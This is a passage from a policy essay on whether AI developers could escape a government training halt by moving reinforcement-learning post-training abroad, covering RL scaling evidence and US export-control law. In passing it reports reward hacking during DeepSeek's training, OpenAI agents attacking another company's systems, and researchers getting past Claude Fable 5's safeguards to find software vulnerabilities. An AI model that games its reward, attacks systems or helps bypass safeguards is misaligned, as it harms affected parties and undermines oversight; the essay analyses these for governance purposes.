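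These estimates all predate reasoning models. Epoch AI later applied the same idea to o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining computation, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models had a CEG of around 10. Estimates for Anthropic's change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with 10 in the middle. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, because it had few models to fit and had to guess which ones shared a base model.

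A tenfold increase equals a little over a year of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also counts improvements in pretraining methods and estimates that effective training computation grows more than tenfold a year. By that measure, the introduction of reasoning training was equivalent to about one year of pretraining progress on the tests where it helped.

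The same essay estimates that post-training improvements raise the growth in effective computation from more than 10 times a year to more than 30. If so, they multiply effective computation by about three each year, or roughly a third of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. A halt that stopped every advance in pretraining but left post-training unrestricted might then slow progress to a third of its former speed. This estimate is rough because it assumes that post-training would keep improving at the same rate on an ageing base model.

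*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the gap between base models and post-trained ones depends on the task, so it would also be a mistake to apply one multiplier to every task. Base models with more pretraining computation sometimes score lower than smaller ones, but the best post-trained scores rise much more consistently with pretraining computation. Post-training seems to bring out benefits of pretraining that a test of the base model can miss. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts any saving in computation as software progress, whether it comes from a new training method or from better data, so a high CEG for a reasoning model may partly reflect better problems and worked solutions. A relocating developer would have to take that data along or rebuild it.

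### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models also do better because they write more before answering, which takes computation every time somebody uses them. Epoch AI tried to separate this effect from that of training by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Extended thinking increased the model's output 10 to 20 times. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the apparent effect of training may also come from longer answers.

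RL can also improve accuracy without making answers longer. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports scores before and after RL on six tests, including mathematics, coding, software engineering and agent work. The model became more accurate while using fewer tokens. It has only about three billion weights, so this doesn't show how much of a frontier model's improvement comes from longer answers.

Thinking time still counts toward premise 4, because a model that can make good use of 30,000 tokens is more capable than one that can't, and it learns to do so in post-training. Running the model afterwards does take more chips. That is a serious expense for a company serving millions of customers, but a much smaller obstacle for someone who wants a few hundred copies to look for security flaws or do AI research.

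### Why the gains are largest where answers are easy to check

Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on all the tests in its collection. Only about 10% of the tests showed no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than five percentage points. The gains were much larger in mathematics and programming than in creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o.

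A program can mark a model's answers in mathematics and programming. To score essays, the developer usually needs another model, and the model in training can learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes instead of writing better essays. This is known as reward hacking, and DeepSeek ran into it. In the last RL stage for R1, DeepSeek used human-preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

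The speed of testing also matters. DeepSeek said R1 had improved little at software engineering because each test took so long to run that the company had done little RL on such tasks. The gains of o3, GPT-5 and Composer 2.5 suggest that developers largely overcame this obstacle within a year or so by building more coding environments and running many of them at once. Post-training has become able to improve more kinds of work as developers have found ways to score them, for instance by having specialists write rubrics. Epoch AI expects the benefits to spread but to remain larger where work is easier to check.

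Security work fits this pattern well. A scoring program can check whether an agent has read a protected file or crashed a program. In AI research, it can time a faster version of training code or measure the error of a small model trained with new settings. Developers have an interest in such tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that Google's researchers have sought machine-learning environments and that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. There are few public comparisons on a fixed base model in either field, so the case for large gains rests mainly on how closely the work resembles programming.

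A halt would mainly target these same abilities. OpenAI's first pause in 2026 followed an attack by its own agents on another company's systems, and Amodei's proposed speed limit concerns AI that improves AI. If a government halted only pretraining because of either danger, developers could still use RL, which may be the phase best suited to increasing that danger. The government would have the same problem if RL moved abroad, even if the relocated model became no better at most ordinary work.

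Evidence on open-ended work is thinner. Kourabi and Patel cite an OpenAI test called GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides. The experts judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good as the professional's about 71% of the time. Kourabi and Patel caution that the tasks are unusually specific, with the instructions and documents supplied.

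Standard tests have a similar weakness. Epoch AI points out that they tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind reasoning models do best on, and that real work may be messier. Epoch thinks it plausible that reasoning models help a lot with a wide range of real tasks, but says it is hard to be certain.

Nearly all CEG estimates rely on tests of this kind, so they may overstate the gains on open-ended work. In AI research, if a developer moved post-training abroad, its model would probably get better at writing and speeding up code sooner than at deciding which experiments are worth running.

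## How far the base model limits later gains

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 made their large gains starting from models that had received little RL of this kind. Under a long halt, a developer would have to keep improving the same base model after making those early gains. Premise 4 could therefore be true at the start of a halt and false later, depending on how fast the gains shrink and where they stop.

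### The RL scaling curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how a model's accuracy rises with RL computation when the base model and the training problems stay the same. They found that an S-shaped curve fits the results well:

Gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)ᴮ)

The gain is the model's accuracy minus R₀, its accuracy before RL. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited RL. C is the RL computation used so far, and Cmid is the amount at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

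For example, a model that starts at 20% accuracy with a ceiling of 60% has R₀ = 0.2 and A = 0.6. If B = 1, its accuracy is 40% when C equals Cmid, 52% at four times Cmid, and about 58% at sixteen times Cmid. Going from four to sixteen times Cmid adds less than six percentage points and takes twelve times as much computation as the first twenty points did. If B were 2, the model would reach about 58% at only four times Cmid, but its ceiling would still be 60%.

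The study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each. To test the curve's predictions, they fitted it to the early part of a run and then let the run continue. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65 by 100,000 hours. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours still matched the results at 45,000. Ceilings from three repeats of the same run varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error.

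They also fitted a power law, the kind of formula researchers use for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Anyone who extrapolates from a company's early RL results could make the same mistake.

The ceiling depends on the training setup as well as the base model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the small model and overtook the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL computation. Under a halt on pretraining, a developer whose gains had run out could still change its training methods, problems and rollout length, but it could switch to a bigger base model only if it already had one.

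These runs were small by frontier standards. The longest took about 4,200 GB200-days. Even counting each GB200 as four H100s, that is less than a thirtieth of the lowest estimate given earlier for RL on one of this year's Claude models. Khatri and colleagues left agentic training for future work. They give good evidence that gains on a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems level off, but nobody outside the frontier companies knows how close the largest models are to their ceilings.

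Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), its method for long RL runs, and the model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes continuing from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, which made rare successes easier to find and each update less noisy. After another 394 hours on 64 H100s, the model's mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 63.7 and its coding score from 52.0 to 56.6. Nvidia concludes that such plateaus come from too little exploration and are not a fundamental limit of RL. But the additional gains were modest, and they would also be consistent with a limit a few points above the first plateau.

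*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a small experiment that suggests why some RL runs stall. It used arithmetic problems that a model can solve by reasoning either forwards or backwards. Models fine-tuned on only one strategy improved under RL and then stuck at about 60% or 50%. A model fine-tuned on both kept improving, because RL taught it which to use for each type of problem. For a relocating developer, this would make the variety of methods in the base model and its fine-tuning data more important than the length of the RL run.

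### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, pretraining largely fixes what the model can ever do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so when k is large, a problem the model rarely solves counts almost as much as one it always solves.

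Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing k attempts at each problem. The RL models did better when k was small, but as it rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved around 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved.

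RL can shrink the set of problems a model can solve, even while raising its average success rate. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and RL raises the first to 100% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to borderline problems like the second, where the base model rarely uses a correct approach and RL commits it to a different one.

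Two later papers support the sceptical view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty published RL models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight tries. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed about five of these wins.

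Yang's comparison is especially relevant to relocation because all twenty models started from models that could already reason at length. A frontier developer that continued training a finished product would be in a similar position. However, the largest had only 32 billion weights, and all twenty had trained on competition mathematics, so the result may not carry over to a large company training on thousands of different environments.

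Other researchers have found exceptions. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL reported that about 2,000 steps of RL on mixed reasoning tasks gave a small model solution strategies its base model lacked. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics problems and found that its entire gain came from finishing in time. Both findings could be right, since they concern different tasks.

The evidence is clearer for *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each test problem, its RL version solved 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The RL version solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. A general model's pretraining data probably contains little of this specialised task, which may have left more to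 learn.

A developer can also try to widen the range deliberately. Cheng and colleagues found that extra rollouts on hard problems helped a model solve more of them, while on easy problems they mostly made it more consistent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that selects problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to reinforce what the model learns. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers gave the weaker model new ways of reasoning. A company trying to catch up could use a stronger model this way, but one at the frontier would need human experts or some other source of guidance.

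Even if RL adds only reliability, it can make a large practical difference. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to two. Where a program can check the result, as in a search for software flaws, a developer with enough chips could run the 100 attempts and skip the RL. But an agent acting in the world may get only one attempt, in which case extra chips could not substitute for RL in this way.

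### Long tasks are different

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 50 steps and each has to go right, an agent that gets 90% of steps right finishes about one time in 200, while one that gets 99% right finishes 60% of the time. On a 200-step task, the first agent would succeed less than once in a billion attempts, so its pass@256 would be practically zero. An observer would conclude that the agent lacks the ability to do the task, although it gets each step right 90% of the time.

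In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL lets a model solve questions that its base model can't. Their model had 7 billion weights and could search a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding who directed a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 of these questions, the base model solved 77 and the RL model 81. On mathematics without the search tool, both solved 84. Fine-tuning on expert examples of the same training questions lowered the count from 77 to 73, so the improvement came from the model's own trial and error rather than from seeing the questions.

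The difference on two-search questions is small. The RL model got five right that the other model missed, and missed one that the other got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to RL would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence. They tested agents on four kinds of interactive task, including coding and database queries, and found that the RL models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. When the agents could take only a few turns, the advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed.

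To find the cause, researchers put the base and RL versions of one model in identical situations and compared their next moves. The RL model made the better move in only 46.8% of the coding situations, but in 67.3% of those right after a mistake. Starting from the same mistakes, it completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with the base model's 22.9%. RL had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which prevents one bad step from ruining a long attempt.

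Zhu and colleagues also used small models, but their result fits what the frontier companies are trying to do with agentic training. The sceptical findings about pass@k come mostly from single answers to mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence that a base model sets a low limit on what an agent can learn to do over hundreds of steps. That kind of long agentic work would matter most in a halt.

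### How pretraining shapes later RL

These studies mostly take the base model as given. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Doing so with large language models would cost too much, so they used chess, which small models can play reasonably well and where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then took models at 36 combinations of size and amount of pretraining, fine-tuned each on examples of reasoning about moves, and trained it with RL on chess puzzles. A model got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

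Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining reached higher puzzle scores with the same amount of RL, and this correlation grew stronger as RL continued. Models pretrained on more games also gained more points for each tenfold increase in RL computation.

Pretraining also seemed to affect the ceiling. Only the models with 20 million weights trained long enough for the team to estimate where their scores would level off. Across ten such runs, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and the better-pretrained models had higher ceilings. Size can't explain the range, because all ten models were the same size. If large language models behave similarly, a developer limited to last year's base model would have a later start and a lower limit, and more RL would not remove that limit.

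When the team looked at individual moves, they found that both sides of the pass@k dispute were partly right. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought up correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Overall, RL left pass@16 nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly, while spending the same computation on more pretraining could raise it further. Shen and colleagues report that extended pretraining consistently improved pass@k at large k. For pass@1, extra pretraining helped less as the total budget grew, and the best split gave a larger share to RL. For the 20-million-weight model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

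The team repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-weight language model, taking 14 copies at different points in pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The copies with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers warn against using the chess figures to predict how language models will behave, since chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and requires no knowledge of the world.

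### What each further gain costs

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose reading of OpenAI's o1 chart appeared earlier, argues that the cost of computation will stop the gains well before any ceiling does. According to Epoch AI, Ord compared that chart with a second one OpenAI published beside it. Letting the model use 100 times more computation to think about each problem raised its mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL computation gained only about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more computation.

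Ord also argues that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, and that these outputs make every later use more expensive.

Poor returns from RL matter little while RL is a small part of total training computation. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. If the two are already equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer under a halt would find that even harder, because it couldn't count on having ten times as many chips abroad.

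In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on RL's sparse feedback, Ord estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. He guesses that this will limit models' breadth more than their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games through RL, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects its developers never had in mind. If Ord is right, a model that improved only through RL would get much better at the tasks in its environments but gain few unexpected abilities elsewhere.

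Epoch AI accepts that RL gains come largely with longer outputs, but argues that the extra cost is short-lived. It estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at around a third of the price. Some of these savings come from new small base models that match older large ones, and a halt on pretraining would end that source. Developers could still cut costs by training models to reason more briefly, making their software more efficient and buying better chips.

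Epoch AI's doubts about reading a slope off OpenAI's unlabelled chart apply to this comparison too. Epoch AI also points out that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as fast with added computation as the one DeepSeek had used. That study was at a much smaller scale than o1, but it shows how much the slope depends on the method. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as describing OpenAI's early methods on one contest.

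Dario Amodei is more optimistic. In the interview with Patel, he said that Anthropic sees scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, as other companies had reported for mathematics contests. He also expects RL to generalise as developers broaden their environments. He compared this to the step from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. He said that Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. That contradicts Ord's expectation about breadth, but Amodei gave no figures and has a commercial interest in the answer.

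Amodei and Ord agree that scores rise with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. In Ord's analysis, this is why further gains from RL take so much computation. Shen and colleagues show mathematically that the middle of the S-shaped curve also looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Anthropic could see steady gains on every task today and still reach a limit later.

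### Short halts and long halts

If returns are logarithmic, the RL a model has already had matters a great deal. Suppose a developer moves abroad with a fixed number of chips and trains one model continuously. A fresh base model has had the equivalent of one month of RL on those chips, and an older model has had twelve. If each tenfold increase in RL adds 16.5 points, as on OpenAI's chart for o1, the gains would be:

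| Further RL during the halt | Fresh base model | Heavily trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 points | 2 points |
| 12 months | 18 points | 5 points |
| 36 months | 26 points | 10 points |

The heavily trained model takes three years to gain what the fresh one gains in three months. The table leaves out the ceiling, so it probably overstates the gains over longer halts. It also leaves out any improvements in the developer's methods, better tasks or added chips, all of which would raise the figures. The comparison between the columns is more useful than any single number.

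A developer with a fresh base model would lose little by stopping pretraining for a few months, because it would probably have spent that time on RL anyway. In a halt of a year or so, its progress would depend on how much RL the model had already had and whether the developer could keep its research going. If outsiders are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, that base supported about 18 months of rapid progress, until late 2025. But OpenAI started with very little RL, increased it enormously, probably added midtraining and had its full research staff throughout. A relocated developer starting from this year's models would be unlikely to match that progress.

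Over several years, premise 4 becomes much weaker. The developer would need more and more computation for each gain, and the chess results suggest that a rival with newer pretraining would both improve faster and have a higher limit. The old base model's training data would also become increasingly out of date on recent events and software, although midtraining could help. Gains on long agentic tasks might last longest, because they seem to depend less on what the base model can do in a single attempt.

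The effect of a halt depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027. If a halt on all training started before then, Anthropic would have only the base models it already has. If the halt started just after pretraining finished, Anthropic would have a new base model with nearly all of the RL still to do, and it would gain far more by moving that RL abroad. If a government announced a halt months in advance, companies would have a reason to finish pretraining first. Officials judging the risk would want to know which unreleased base models each developer holds and how much RL each model has had.

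A halt in one country might also fail to keep a relocated company on its old base model. Cursor has shown that an American company can build a strong coding model on a Chinese open-weight base. If foreign developers kept publishing better base models, a relocated company could switch to a new one every year, repeat its RL and get the large early gains each time. Its limit would then rise with the best open model available, and the age of its own pretraining would matter less.

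## Whether home-country law would follow the work abroad

A developer could keep training abroad only as long as its home government let it. Premise 5 is that the government cannot or will not stop the work. The United States is the most important case because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are based there and American companies design most of the chips a developer would need abroad.

### The argument that frontier companies cannot leave

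Redwood Research argues that the president could stop a whole company from leaving without new legislation. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology, and its list already includes advanced AI chips. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A company setting up overseas would have to deal with foreign landlords, suppliers and banks, so Redwood expects IEEPA to apply even if the company moved no chips. Wilfully violating either law is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

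Redwood also argues that a company couldn't realistically abandon its American assets. Most of the data centres that frontier companies use belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose AI data centres are almost all in the United States. Replacing the chips in them would be very hard, because the US government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chip manufacturer that supplied the company. The company would lose its American investors, and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer.

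A whole company could not leave quietly either, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate and large sums of money would have to move. Redwood compares the likely shock to that of Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects the publicity to push the president to act quickly.

One reader who commented on the essay asked how its argument fits with a government that was going out of its way to let Nvidia sell chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The essay's author accepted the easing as weak evidence of a more permissive government, but pointed out that Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States when it sells chips abroad, while a frontier company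 that left would take its profits and jobs with it.

Another commenter argued that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install new ones. That is a fair point about a slow departure, but the government's influence over chip manufacturers would apply to new chips too. Others thought Redwood had understated its case. One cited figures showing that venture capitalists invested $340 billion in the United States in 2025 and only $58 billion in Europe, and thought the money alone would keep companies at home.

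The most important objection for post-training concerns the weights. Redwood states that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but a commenter replied that no export restriction seemed to cover AI weights.

### What the law covers today

The commenter was right about the standing rules. An American company can generally send an unreleased model to its own data centre in Europe without a licence, unless the government has told it otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

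The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that, of everything connected with an AI model, weights are "the cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology.

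Some legal doubt remains. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS's June letter did not identify any such item. The government could probably name one for a model that is good at cyberattacks, since the regulations already cover some software for attacking computers. It might be harder to name one for a model with broad, general abilities.

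IEEPA is less suited to controlling weights than Redwood suggests. The Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and according to the Harvard essay this exemption arguably covers a frontier model. A court might treat a company's secret weights differently from a published book, but no court has decided the question. The exemption would protect payments for rented chips much less. IEEPA also requires a threat from abroad, whereas here an American company would be creating the threat. Redwood expects courts to agree that the risk of frontier AI falling outside American control meets this requirement.

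A halt could make these questions less important by directly forbidding the company to train anywhere in the world. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If the halt didn't mention training abroad, the company would have a serious argument that it was free to continue there, and the government would have to rely on export controls and IEEPA. If the halt expressly banned training abroad, an American company that did it would be breaking the same law as one that trained in California. The halt could also make the company responsible for its foreign subsidiaries and forbid it to use or sell at home any model trained in breach of the halt.

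### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

An export restriction held up Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 1 July 2026) greatly overstated its scope by reporting that it had forced the company to "halt its activities for two weeks".

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned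 of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that access to its other models continued. The order did not concern training. On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

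The episode shows that the government can act against an American developer in a single evening. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the department had exceeded its powers.

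The order would probably have been easier to defend if applied to a developer moving its training than to Anthropic's customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights. A developer that copied its weights to a foreign data centre would be sending the technology itself out of the country, which is a much more ordinary export. Read literally, Lutnick's letter already covered this, so for 18 days Anthropic would have needed a licence to send either model to its own data centre in Europe.

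The order was also unusually easy to enforce because Fable 5 was a public product, so anyone could check that it had gone offline. A training run in a rented data centre is much less visible, and the episode provides no evidence about how quickly officials would find one.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

The closest precedent for training abroad under a restriction is Alibaba and ByteDance's use of Southeast Asian data centres, which the Financial Times reported in 2025. According to Digital Watch, this increased after April of that year, when the United States limited sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The companies leased space in data centres run by non-Chinese firms. DeepSeek could keep training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

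Leasing mattered because American rules already restricted buying. Since 2023, exporting advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world has required a licence (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's branch in Malaysia could not buy the chips without one, but it could rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

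The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to end this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computation to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working in 16-bit arithmetic:

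990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese customer could still rent enough chips for a project the size of INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect trained on 512 H200s, chips with the same peak speed as H100s. The lowest earlier estimate for RL on one of this year's Claude models, 9,300 H100s for 60 days, is about twelve times the threshold. The United States has therefore shown that it can write a rule strict enough to cover frontier post-training as well as pretraining.

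The rule applies to foreign data centres through their chips. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers later changes in use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers may need a licence before giving a Chinese company access above the threshold. Data centres that already provide such access must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could matter even to an operator in Malaysia with no assets in the United States, because it will want to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

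Moonshot expects the loss of this computation to hurt. It usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the interval could stretch to twelve months or more if Moonshot lost all overseas access. Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights in November. One source said the new rule could delay it until 2027, although American companies' defences against distillation had already held it up. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

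These companies had their own government's support and were not escaping an order from it. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new rule. Moonshot can also fall back on chips at home, which is presumably why it expects slower releases rather than an end to them. A developer under a halt could not legally do the same, so it would have to stop training if it lost its foreign data centre.

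Of the two American actions, the rule on overseas data centres came nineteen months after the H20 limit, while Anthropic had 90 minutes. A developer escaping an American halt would be more like Anthropic, because the government could give orders to the company itself. If the government had to work entirely through foreign data-centre owners, it could be as slow as it was with the data-centre rule.

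### A developer that moves only post-training

Redwood's obstacles don't all apply equally to a developer that keeps its headquarters in the United States and moves only post-training.

The chip obstacle weakens most. The earlier estimates for RL ranged from 9,300 to about 146,000 H100s for 60 days, and a ban on taking chips out of the United States would not affect a developer that rented them abroad.

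The November rule may make renting easier for American companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but excludes most shipments for companies with headquarters in the United States. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones they expect to lose. But exporters that use the exclusion have to report it, so officials would have some record of the chips American companies got in those countries.

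The government would still have ways to stop the work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres abroad and would have to obey American orders. Foreign operators depend on chips made with American technology, and the November rule kept a provision that extends US controls to such chips anywhere in the world. BIS could write a similar rule requiring a licence before a data centre trains models for a developer under a halt. No such rule exists today, and if BIS took as long to write it as it took to write the rule for Chinese customers, a short halt would end before the rule was in place.

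The developer has to get its base model's weights abroad, and the government could forbid that on the day the halt began with a letter like the one to Anthropic. If the developer already serves customers from foreign data centres, copies of its released models may already be there. Under the export regulations, a "transfer" includes a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country, so a letter could also cover switching those copies from serving customers to training. But export controls do little to stop a company from using an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Composer 2.5 shows how much an American company can achieve by starting from such a model. To stop such a company, the government would have to act on its chips, payments or people.

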